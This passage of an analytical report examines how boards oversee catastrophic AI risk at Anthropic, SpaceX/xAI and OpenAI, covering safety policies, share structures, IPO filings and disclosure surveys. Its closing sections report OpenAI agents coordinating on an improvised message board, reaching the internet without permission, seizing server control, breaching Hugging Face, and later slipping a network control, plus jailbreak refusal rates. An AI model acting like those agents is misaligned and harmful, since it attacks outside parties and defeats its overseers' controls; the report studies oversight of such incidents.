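| Report that relies heavily on marginal risk analysis | Cannot approve it alone | Must approve | Must approve |
| Changes to the policy | Propose | Approves | Consulted |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Not specified | Consulted | Must approve |
| Employees' reports of possible breaches | The officer receives and addresses them | Updated every quarter | Not specified |

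The trust's right to approve some reports is new since 2023, when Anthropic's description of the trust included no power to approve or block anything about a model. The board and the trust must both approve these reports, so the trustees can refuse one even if every director supports it.

The weak point is the trigger, because the policy does not state who determines whether marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision. The policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for interpreting it, so the officer may decide whether their own approval is enough. Directors and trustees can object when they see the report, but only after management has made its decision.

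Suppose Halden, the imaginary developer whose model can help attack a power grid, adopted the same rule, and two competitors sold models with similar abilities. If Halden's report argues that its filters make the model safe enough and mentions the competitors only in passing, the directors are just notified, but if it argues that attackers could use a competitor's model instead, they must vote. The facts are the same in both reports, so the drafters can strongly influence whether the board votes.

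### When the directors see it

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with each new model. The report covers the models in public use on a date up to 30 days before publication, along with some powerful models that only Anthropic's staff use. Customers may have a model for months before the directors receive a report on it.

Under the 2024 version of the policy, the board and the trust received full reports before a release. The current version has no equivalent rule. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. But the policy's steps for sending documents to the board apply to the periodic reports, not these analyses.

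If Halden issued a risk report on April 30, its next would be due by October 30, so it could release the power-grid model on June 15 without first sending its directors any risk document. Management might brief them anyway, and a sensible board would insist on it. Anthropic's policy entitles the trust to regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards, but it has no matching clause for the board.

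The timing also weakens the right to approve, because customers will already be using most of the models covered by a report that relies on marginal risk analysis when the board and the trust vote on it. A refusal could stop later releases and further development, but the policy does not specify what would happen to the models already on sale.

Anthropic has retained a narrower promise to delay models. It applies once a model can automate the company's research or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs.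 The policy does not give the board a specific role in judging whether either condition is met. Since April, the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances.

### Complaints and outside reviews

Anthropic employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. They can choose between at least two recipients, the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated procedure that also lets employees ask informally whether something would be a breach.

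The board receives a quarterly update on these reports, including those that the company investigated and found baseless, so management cannot keep a complaint from the directors by rejecting it. If a complaint proves correct and involves a material safety risk, management must notify the board promptly, and Anthropic "may" also tell the public. Under the 2023 policy, quarterly reports of failures went to both the board and the trust, but the current policy mentions only the board.

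In April 2026, version 3.2 also gave the trust powers over outside review. The trust can require Anthropic to commission a review of all or part of a risk report, and can choose whether the review is public or private. It must also approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They see the report with almost nothing removed. In a public review, they may publish criticisms of the company's reasoning and conduct, provided they don't disclose its confidential information.

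These powers suit five part-time trustees, who cannot check a safety assessment themselves but can hire someone who can. Anthropic cannot choose a friendly reviewer over their objection.

Unless the trust requests it, outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the trust can each decide that too much is missing, so management cannot avoid a review by calling its redactions minor.

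The review may still come too late for the directors. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, then asks for their comments within 30 days. It hopes that reviews will eventually be finished before the directors and trustees consider a report, but does not promise this. If the board had to approve a report, it could vote before the reviewers had commented.

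Separately, Anthropic commissions an outside check about once a year on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This could reveal that a report never reached the board, but not that the board misjudged it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment of the February rewrite, the AI governance research organisation GovAI welcomed the new risk reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI also thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. The assessment predates the trust's powers over outside review, which partly address the concern about self-reporting.

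### From confidential draft to the Nasdaq

Anthropic submitted its draft S-1 to the SEC on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026). The SEC's staff let a company keep such a draft confidential until 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings at which it presents the offering to investors. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26 and amended it on November 2 to add its third-quarter results. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, it began the roadshow on November 10, 15 days after publishing the S-1.

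On November 18 Anthropic priced about 980 million shares at $83 each, and trading began the next morning. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it. Buyers in a new US listing normally pay within two business days of pricing, so the sale should have closed by about November 20.

The public had 24 days between the S-1 and the first trade to study a structure with five classes of shares, a trust, a founders' company and a new board committee.

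### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a two-member safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article on the S-1. The members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Neither works for Anthropic, so the committee is more independent than OpenAI's first safety committee, where six of the nine members were employees.

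Narasimhan has relevant experience because he runs a business that must prove its products safe before it can sell them. But neither he nor the committee's other member made his career in AI, and both would depend on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to explain what test results mean. With only two members, neither can outvote the other, so a disagreement would hold up a release if the committee had to approve it, but let it through if the committee could only block it.

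The Responsible Scaling Policy gives powers to the board and the trust but does not mention the committee, so it does not settle which right the committee has. The full board of seven, which includes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, votes on risk reports, receives quarterly updates on complaints and decides on changes to the policy. Any further role for the committee would have to come from its charter, which Anthropic does not have to publish.

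Anthropic could use this committee as the independent board committee that the White House accord calls for.

### The trust's votes and the founders' votes

The trust holds a single Class T share, which usually gives it no vote except on directors. The Tech Portal reports that this share elects four of the seven directors. The position is more complicated in Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*:

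- The trust alone elects three directors.
- The other shareholders elect three, and the founders have most of the votes in those elections.
- The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee.

Head Topics expects the founders to control the nominating committee. If they do, the trust's majority depends on a director who needs the founders' approval.

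Suppose the trustees conclude that Anthropic should replace its chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they cannot dismiss him themselves, so they need a majority of the board. Their three directors vote to replace him, and the three elected by shareholders vote to keep him. The seventh director then decides. If that seat is empty because the committee has rejected every candidate, the vote is tied and he stays.

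One argument for requiring consent for one of the trust's four seats is that, without it, three of the five trustees could take over a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The requirement also pushes both sides toward a director each can tolerate, who may judge a disputed release better than a loyalist of either side. But it makes the trust's control of the board conditional, and a reader who sees only "four of seven" would not know that.

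Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own Founder LLC, which holds the only Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including elections for the three board seats that the trust does not influence. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a majority of the founders decides how to cast those votes, so any four of them can decide the outcome. In the draft filing, Anthropic justified this arrangement by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

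The founders can also defeat any shareholder proposal, such as one asking the board to publish the safety committee's charter, because all other votes total only 49.9%. If a proposal won 20% of the vote with the founders opposed, about 40% of the other votes would have supported it (20 / 49.9). Anthropic's future voting results will need this correction, as Alphabet's do.

Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because of the trust's power over the board, according to KSL. Controlled companies don't need an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic uses this exemption to give a committee seat to Daniela Amodei, its president, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister. The trust's power to choose directors therefore legally allows a founder to help decide whether to accept one of the trust's candidates.

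### Changing or outlasting the trust

In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large. The S-1 should have made this clearer, because companies must attach their charters to it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer on AI, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no economic value and carry votes on a limited set of matters.

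If that reading is right, outside investors cannot remove the trust's powers without the founders' support. This eases the fear that a few large shareholders would dismantle the trust after it cost them money. But the founders, whom the trust is supposed to check, could overrule it with the support of their own staff.

The founders' power is not permanent. Once most of them have left and the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups, with one elected each year for a three-year term. A hostile buyer who won every election would still need two annual meetings to replace most of the directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the board has split.

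He also describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and its recent appointments support that description. Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health, is still the chair. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, had joined. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported the October appointment of Christopher Stubbs, a physicist, and lists Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, among the other members. None of these four has a background comparable to that of Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, who had founded an AI safety research centre.

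That matters less now that the trustees can commission outside reviews and don't have to judge test results alone. Bernanke also has relevant experience, because he chaired the Federal Reserve when it proposed its rule on bank risk committees. But trustees need some knowledge of the subject to know which reports deserve a review.

### The public benefit statement

As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a disclosure duty that most listed companies do not. Its charter, as quoted by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, gives its public purpose as to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must balance that purpose, shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

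Delaware requires the company to report to its shareholders at least once every two years. The statement must cover four subjects:

- the objectives the board has set for promoting the public benefit and the interests of those affected
- the standards the board has adopted to measure progress
- facts, based on those standards, about how far the company has met its objectives
- an assessment of its success

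The law does not require the company to publish the statement or have it audited, though its charter or bylaws may. The board also sets the objectives and the standards, and nothing requires it to choose an objective it might miss. A board that wanted to report on its own oversight could adopt an objective such as "the safety committee reviews the test results of every major model before release" and then disclose how often it had met it.

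Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) goes beyond the legal minimum because it is public and the company promises to publish a new one every year. It assesses progress toward five goals, beginning with solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety "a universal practice backstopped by law". The others concern democracy and global stability, prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits. The report closes with a commentary by the trust, where the trustees can regularly tell the public if they are dissatisfied.

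The report's contents list has no section on the board. Its five goals describe the state of the world, and Anthropic can make progress toward all of them without any director questioning a release. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". Publishing how many risk reports the board and the trust had each approved, queried or sent back would be consistent with that.

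Few people can sue to enforce the duty to balance. Shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can do so only if together they own at least 2% of its shares or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million bought about 24,100 Anthropic shares, so a modest fund could qualify. Members of the public cannot sue under this law, even though the directors must weigh their interests. If shareholders do sue, a court would uphold any balancing decision by informed, disinterested directors unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it.

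So the form mainly protects directors who choose caution. Shareholders would struggle to win a suit over lost sales if Anthropic's board held back a model for three months, and would find it just as hard to win one if the board released a dangerous model after weighing the interests of those affected.

### SpaceX

SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June 2026 public offering, a record until Anthropic's offering. The total rose to $85.7 billion after its banks sold their extra allotment of shares. The offer price valued the company at about $1.77 trillion. SpaceX owns xAI, so it is a frontier AI developer as well as a rocket and satellite company.

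The Straits Times observes that SpaceX's offering concentrated power in Elon Musk, its chief executive, whereas Anthropic's plan divides power among seven founders. If Anthropic's directors held back a model against Dario Amodei's wishes, he would need the support of at least three other founders to use the Class F votes against the directors whom shareholders elect, and the trust would still choose its own directors. A SpaceX director who held back an xAI model against Musk's wishes would be opposing the person with the most influence over who sits on the board.

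The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, opposes unequal voting rights and asks any company that goes public with them to end them within seven years. Anthropic's founder share ends when enough founders have gone, which could take decades.

SpaceX is also not a public benefit corporation, so its directors do not have to give shareholders periodic statements about the public interest, and they have less legal protection if they put safety ahead of profit. They can still argue that a disaster would be bad for business, which is often true, but that argument is weakest when the disaster is unlikely and would mostly harm outsiders.

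Shareholders may also find it harder to challenge poor oversight. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so Delaware's Caremark duty does not bind its directors. A 2025 Texas law lets a listed company bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than a set fraction of its shares, up to 3%. At SpaceX's offer valuation, 3% would be about $53 billion of stock. Delaware has no such minimum, and the shareholders who sued over Blue Bell and Boeing would have had little chance of meeting one that high.

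The reasoning in *Marchand* is also hard to apply to SpaceX. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was plainly central to the company. For a board that supervises rockets, satellites and AI models, several subjects could each count as central. When SpaceX sends out its first proxy statement, it could comply with Item 407(h) by describing how the board oversees risk across the group, without distinguishing the risk of a failed launch from the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon.

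### OpenAI

OpenAI can keep its draft S-1 confidential until 15 days before a roadshow. Until then, the main sources of information about its board are its safety frameworks, its announcements and the conditions set by two attorneys general. Under the Preparedness Framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees management's safety decisions, but the committee's power to halt a release comes from OpenAI's agreement with California.

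A public S-1 could show how far the SSC's approval right over safety matters extends. That right comes from a contract between OpenAI's nonprofit and its business, which OpenAI has not had to publish. A company must attach to its S-1 any important contract outside the ordinary course of business, and usually its contracts with major shareholders. This contract appears to fit both descriptions. OpenAI could ask to black out sensitive terms, but investors would have good reason to want to know which decisions the committee must approve.

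The S-1 would also attach legal liability to OpenAI's description of the committee. The directors of the company selling the shares are liable for falsehoods in its S-1, but Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, must not sit on that company's board. The directors liable for the filing's description of the committee would therefore probably not include the person who knows most about what it has done, but would include directors who had never attended its meetings.

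### The three companies side by side

| | Anthropic | SpaceX (xAI) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage in late November 2026 | Listed on November 19 | Listed in June | Draft submitted in June; no listing planned before 2027 |
| Legal form | Delaware public benefit corporation | Texas corporation | Delaware public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control |
| Who has most power over the choice of directors | The trust, for three or four seats of seven; the founders, for the rest | Elon Musk | The nonprofit's board |
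| Who would have to give way for directors to hold back a model | The chief executive, and the founders if they supported him | Musk | The chief executive; the SSC can halt a release |
| Periodic statement on the public benefit | At least every two years by law; yearly and public by promise | Not required | At least every two years by law; also a yearly report on its mission |
| First Item 407(h) description of risk oversight | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | After it lists |

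OpenAI's directors have the strongest formal power over a release, but OpenAI has published the least in securities filings. Anthropic has disclosed the most about who receives which document, but the additional detail mostly shows how little its directors have to approve, because its policy leaves nearly all decisions on individual models to management.

### Whether the filings bind anyone

Critics of Anthropic's structure doubt that the filing commits the company to much. Experts cited in Head Topics note that Anthropic has wide latitude to decide what counts as a benefit to society. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the trust can hold the company accountable on safety only to a limited extent.

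The rights the filing describes for Class T and Class F shares are in Anthropic's charter, and a Delaware court would enforce them. If the founders tried to fill one of the trust's three seats, the trustees could sue and would very probably win. The Responsible Scaling Policy is not binding in the same way. Anthropic calls it voluntary, and the board can change it after consulting the trust.

The filing's descriptions of what the company does fall between these two, and the securities laws have real force over them. The company is liable for a material falsehood in an S-1 even if nobody meant to deceive, and buyers can recover up to the offering price. For 980 million shares at $83, the theoretical maximum is $81.3 billion, while the highest penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million. No court would award anything near the maximum for a misleading sentence about a committee,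 because the company could show that most of any fall in the share price had other causes. But even a small fraction of that maximum would exceed every penalty in the AI laws.

That liability, however, covers false descriptions of oversight but not poor oversight. If Anthropic accurately reports that management decides and the board hears about it later, and a catastrophe follows, buyers have no claim under it just because the arrangement was bad. An omission counts only if a rule required the missing fact or if leaving it out made another statement misleading. Form S-1 does not call for Item 407(h), so a company can usually leave out its board's role in overseeing catastrophic risk without breaking the law.

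Liability also depends on whether the filing was accurate when the sale began, so a description that was true in November 2026 does not become false if the company weakens the practice in 2027. Buyers have no loss to recover while the shares, which opened at $111.50, trade above $83.

Investors who bought on the Nasdaq rather than in the offering may also find it harder to sue under this provision. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must show that their own shares were issued under the registration statement they call misleading. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, according to The Tech Portal. Those shares mixed with the new ones in the market, so many later buyers may be unable to prove which kind they bought. They could still sue for fraud, but would have to show that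 the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

Promises about the future are even harder to enforce. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a refusal to slow down alone, since Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but wants any limit on the pace of development to apply across the industry. Dario Amodei went further on the day of the listing, writing, "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems ..." to be confident that they are safe and will stay under human control (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He added that the company would not give in to business or political pressure.

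An investor suing over that statement would have to show that he did not mean it when he made it. Federal law protects many corporate forecasts from private suits, but not those made in connection with an initial public offering, which helps the investor a little. Courts, though, tend to treat such broad assurances as too vague to rely on. A statement that the safety and risk committee must approve each major release would be far easier to test, and would expose the company to far more liability if untrue.

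Anthropic's filing warns investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at a cost to shareholders, according to NDTV Profit. The warning is consistent with Amodei's promise and protects the company from investors who later object to a delay, but it does not require the company to delay anything.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly, according to Head Topics. Anthropic's amended S-1 lists about $895 billion of committed purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the offering brought in about $79 billion more. Its directors could afford to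 hold a model back for a month or even a quarter. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford, because the company has committed to buying the computing power whether or not it has new models to sell.

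## How far disclosure falls short of stated priorities

Anthropic has warned that its AI could one day kill up to 8 billion people, according to a Reuters report on the company's prospectus. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats problems of controlling AI mostly as routine. Even if the danger is only as serious as the prospectus suggests, few subjects should matter more to a board. Yet developers publish far more about the danger than about what their directors do about it. How much more depends heavily on what one counts.

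### Surveys of US companies

Large companies now routinely name AI as a risk. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reports that the share of S&P 500 companies doing so rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. The Conference Board had earlier reported 58% for 2024 (Vien, 2025) and 72% for 2025, the latter based on annual reports filed by August 15 (Carrier Management, 2025). The 83% figure uses data to December, so later filings or a change in counting may explain some of the difference between the two 2025 figures.

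Most of these warnings are about using AI, not catastrophe. In the August count, 38% of companies cited damage to their reputation, such as from a failed AI project or a customer service tool that breaks down. Cybersecurity came next, at 20%. A warning also has little downside for a company and can protect it in court if the risk comes true. The National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of risk factors "inherently defensive". The 83% figure therefore reflects lawyers' caution as well as directors' concern.

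Fewer companies disclose that their boards oversee AI, and estimates of how many vary widely. Wenger counted them for Glass Lewis and Niemann for EY. *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), by the proxy adviser ISS, covered a much larger group, and ISS's sister company ISS-Corporate (2024) made an earlier count.

| Survey | Companies and documents | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500, proxy statements from September 2022 to September 2023 | A board or committee responsible for AI, a director with AI expertise, or an AI ethics board | 15% |
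| ISS-Corporate | The same | An explicit statement that the board or a committee is responsible for AI | 1.6% |
| Wenger, for Glass Lewis | S&P 100, 2025 proxy statements | Oversight of AI by the full board or a committee | 54% |
| Niemann, for EY | Fortune 100, 2025 filings | AI risk cited as part of the board's oversight of risk | 48% |
| Niemann, for EY | The same | At least one committee responsible for AI | 40% |
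| ISS | 3,048 companies in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500, January 2026 | Board-level oversight of AI | 8% |

Company size probably explains most of the difference between 54% and 8%, so both figures could be right. The Russell 3000 is an index of about 3,000 US listed companies, many of them small. If ISS and Glass Lewis had used the same definition, and the 54 companies Glass Lewis found in the S&P 100 were among ISS's 245, the other 191 would come from 2,948 mostly smaller companies, a rate of about 6.5%.

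How a survey defines oversight affects its results as much as company size does. ISS-Corporate's broad measure gives a figure about nine times its narrow one for the same companies, mostly because it counts any company with one director who knows about AI. When two surveys ask nearly the same question of similar companies, their results are close. Glass Lewis found that 63% of the companies disclosing oversight had given it to a committee, or about 34% of the S&P 100. EY's figure for the Fortune 100 was 40%. *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends* (Morrison, 2025) reports that EY's sample was 80 companies with filings up to July 31, 2025.

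The 54% and 83% figures describe different companies, so the difference between them doesn't measure a gap in oversight. The gap is reversed within EY's sample, where 48% of companies cited AI in describing the board's oversight of risk but only 36% gave it a risk factor of its own. The Conference Board's figure is much higher than 36% partly because a company can mention AI as a risk without giving it a separate heading.

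Figures on directors' AI expertise also vary depending on whether they count directors or companies. The Conference Board found AI expertise in the disclosures of 2.7% of S&P 500 directors in 2025. Henderson and Smith put the share at 5% in 2026 but also found that 37% of S&P 500 companies cited AI experience for at least one director. A company with one such director on a board of ten counts toward the 37%, even though it cites no AI experience for the other nine. Among the 3,048 companies ISS examined, 16% had at least one director with AI expertise and 4% had two or more. In a Conference Board survey of 130 executives, 23% called their board highly fluent in AI.

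Disclosure is growing quickly even though no rule specifically requires it. The share of Fortune 100 companies in EY's sample that named a committee for AI rose from 11% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. Most of these companies already named one for cybersecurity in 2018, well before the SEC required it. SC Media cites a PwC survey of directors in which 35% of boards had formally made AI part of their oversight. That survey can include boards that oversee AI without disclosing it, but directors may also overstate their boards' oversight.

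None of these surveys measures oversight of catastrophic risk. A bank whose audit committee reviews its chatbots counts the same as a developer whose directors read the results of tests on whether its models can help build weapons. Glass Lewis counted Meta as having a committee responsible for AI in 2025, based on that spring's proxy statement, but Meta disbanded the committee in June.

### A checklist for frontier developers

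The cybersecurity and climate rules suggest more useful questions, because they break oversight into parts that a reader can look for. Adapted to catastrophic AI risk, they give seven elements:

- Named body: which directors are responsible for the risk.
- Charter and members: who they are, and the document that sets out their duties.
- Information and frequency: what reaches them, from whom and how often.
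- Decision right: whether they only receive notice, or can advise, approve or block.
- Independence and expertise: whether they are independent of management, and whether they can judge the evidence.
- Evidence of use: what they have done, such as holding meetings, requesting changes or delaying a release.
- Outside check: whether anyone outside the company examines its safety work or the oversight of it.

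Most of these elements come from Item 106, the climate standard IFRS S2, and the EU's 2023 reporting standards, but none of them expressly requires a company to disclose decision rights.

The table applies the checklist to four developers, using their charters, proxy statements, safety policies and agreements with governments as of early December 2026.

| Element | Alphabet | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI |
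|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named body | Partly: the full board, with a committee's help "as needed" | Partly: a committee oversees generative AI as product compliance | Disclosed: the board, its safety and risk committee, and the trust | Disclosed: the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) |
| Charter and members | Disclosed | Disclosed | Partly: members | Partly: members |
| Information and frequency | Partly: at least four committee meetings a year | Partly: a yearly review of legal compliance | Disclosed: risk reports every three to six months, complaints every quarter | Partly: briefings before major releases |
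| Decision right | Partly: an unnamed "governance body" approves some releases | Not found | Partly: a vote on some risk reports | Partly: power to halt a release |
| Independence and expertise | Partly: members' careers | Partly: members' identities | Partly: members' careers | Partly: members' careers |
| Evidence of use | Partly: one committee meeting in 2025 | Partly: two meetings of the risk committee in 2025 | Partly: approval of changes to the safety policy | Partly: two delays, revealed in court |
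| Outside check | Partly: an auditor promised by December 31 | Partly: the same promise | Disclosed: reviewers whom the trust must approve | Partly: the same promise as Alphabet and Meta |

OpenAI gets only one "disclosed" rating, although its directors have the strongest formal power of the four. It has named the SSC's members but has not published the board resolution that defines the committee's authority or the contract behind its approval right. An outsider therefore cannot list the decisions that need the committee's vote. OpenAI gets a "partly" for briefings because it has not disclosed which releases count as major or how much notice the directors get.

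Independence and expertise are also rated "partly" because OpenAI disclosed the members' backgrounds but not how it judged their independence. The two delays became public only when Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Evidence of use would have been rated "disclosed" if OpenAI had reported the delays itself, with dates and reasons. OpenAI has promised the White House an outside auditor but does not have one yet.

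Alphabet and Meta publish their committees' charters and members, as companies that have been listed for a long time usually do, but the charters barely mention AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have given named directors responsibility for AI safety, but have not published a charter that sets out what those directors may decide. All four companies disclose least about decision rights and evidence of use.

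The mark "partly" covers practices as different as Meta's yearly review of legal compliance and OpenAI's briefings before releases. The checklist also measures disclosure rather than the quality of oversight. If Halden, the imaginary developer, published a charter under which its safety committee met once a year and could decide nothing, it would still be marked "disclosed" for both its charter and its decision right.

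Three other developers are harder to mark. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has not yet had to send shareholders its first proxy statement as a listed company, although it has joined the promise to hire an outside auditor. Shareholders who submitted a proposal at Alphabet cited Microsoft as a company that had assigned AI or its risks to a board committee. That would earn Microsoft a "partly" for naming a responsible body, the same mark as Meta, because responsibility for AI in general need not include catastrophic risk. In 2025, Amazon's shareholders rejected a request for an assessment of board oversight. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed the White House accord, so neither has joined its signatories in promising to hire an outside auditor.

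The best-known independent ratings do not measure the gap between developers' disclosures and their stated priorities. These ratings are in the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI. The institute's staff collect public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts grades each developer in six areas, including governance and accountability. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest overall grade, C+, and Google DeepMind had a C. The index did not cover Microsoft or Amazon.

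The index's governance area mainly covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. Both matter, since directors may hear bad news only through an employee's complaint. But a company with a public benefit charter and a good whistleblowing policy could do well in this area without disclosing whether its directors can stop a release.

### When OpenAI's directors heard about the Hugging Face breach

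Incidents can show whether information about problems reaches directors. OpenAI's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best documented case, because the company's technical report times many events to the minute. Readers can therefore compare what staff knew with what is public about the board, as shareholders did for Blue Bell's listeria tests.

| Date in 2026 | What staff found or did | What is public about directors |
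|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Around this date, a team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No record of a briefing |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test could continue | No record of a briefing |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server | No record of a briefing |
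| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed | No record of a decision |
| July 19–20 | Staff detected suspicious activity and linked it to the breach of July 11–13 | No record of a briefing |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced the incident | The company was "regularly briefing" the SSC on new controls |
| July 28 | OpenAI published an update | It would review its findings with the SSC once complete |
| August 26 | OpenAI published its technical report | Its safety governance bodies had reviewed the investigation; no dates or decisions |

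The first public sign that the SSC knew of the problem is OpenAI's (2026) announcement of the breach, 24 days after the June alert. Directors may have heard earlier, but the June warnings do not seem to have spread far within the company. OpenAI acknowledges in the technical report that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. If those leaders did not know, the directors probably did not either.

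Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes the June 27 decision to on-call staff. The SSC could have acted on the alert only if someone had told it, and no public record shows that anyone did. Blue Bell's management had the test results but did not pass them to the board, whereas at OpenAI the information seems to have stopped lower down, with the on-call staff.

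Directors are probably easier to forgive when information never reaches senior managers than when the board ignores a warning. But in the Boeing case, the judge treated the first crash as a warning that obliged the board to act. OpenAI's directors had an equivalent warning by July 21, so their oversight of any later incidents deserves stricter judgment.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI hired two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which wrote 91 pages on the incident, compared with OpenAI's 37. OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, which covers how the agents worked together and carried out the attack. That period excludes the June alert, the discovery of the compromised server on July 5 and the company's response after July 19, so the reviewers could not say whether managers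 had passed the warnings upward.

The technical report also sets out a plan to handle such incidents better. OpenAI will define which model behaviours staff must escalate, specify which teams respond, and "clarify decision rights" for steps such as pausing a test or isolating a system. With this last commitment, OpenAI admits fairly directly that it was unclear who could stop the tests. The plan sets no point at which staff must inform the SSC. The report mentions the committee only in its closing paragraph on governance, as a provider of independent oversight.

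Public pressure had focused on the models, and few people outside OpenAI had asked what its Safety and Security Committee knew in June. In July, AI executives called for more detail. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes one question, which was how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI replied that it was conducting a review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", and it later answered the technical questions at length.

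### The training pauses and the two Astra models

After the breach, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It kept some larger runs on hold for longer and restarted the biggest on August 28. The company said it had "incurred great cost", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Experts told the magazine that the computing used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI expected its new controls to increase the computing needed for parts of training by about 20%.

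These were safety decisions with significant downsides for the company, of the kind the SSC exists to oversee. The committee could have demanded the pause, approved it or only heard about it, and its influence would be different in each case. In its July post, OpenAI said it was briefing the committee on the controls "and their impact", so the directors knew how the restrictions were affecting the company. OpenAI did not say whether the directors had asked for more or fewer restrictions.

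The committee is also missing from OpenAI's explanation of its most consequential release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. At that level, a model with suitable tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI cited test results to support its judgment that safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

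The post says "we" judged Astra safe enough to release, but it does not mention the board or the SSC, which had the power to halt the release. It reports how often Astra refused requests but not whether the directors saw that figure before the announcement.

On September 20 another OpenAI agent, which was supposed to be working offline, got past a network control during training and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Under OpenAI's August plan, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. The response seems to have missed this standard less than a month after OpenAI published it. OpenAI then stopped training, testing and tool use for its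 most capable models until it had added further precautions.

An attentive board would have asked about those two and a half hours. OpenAI's directors may well have asked, since the board's Safety and Security Committee was already overseeing the response to the July breach, but there is no public record of it.

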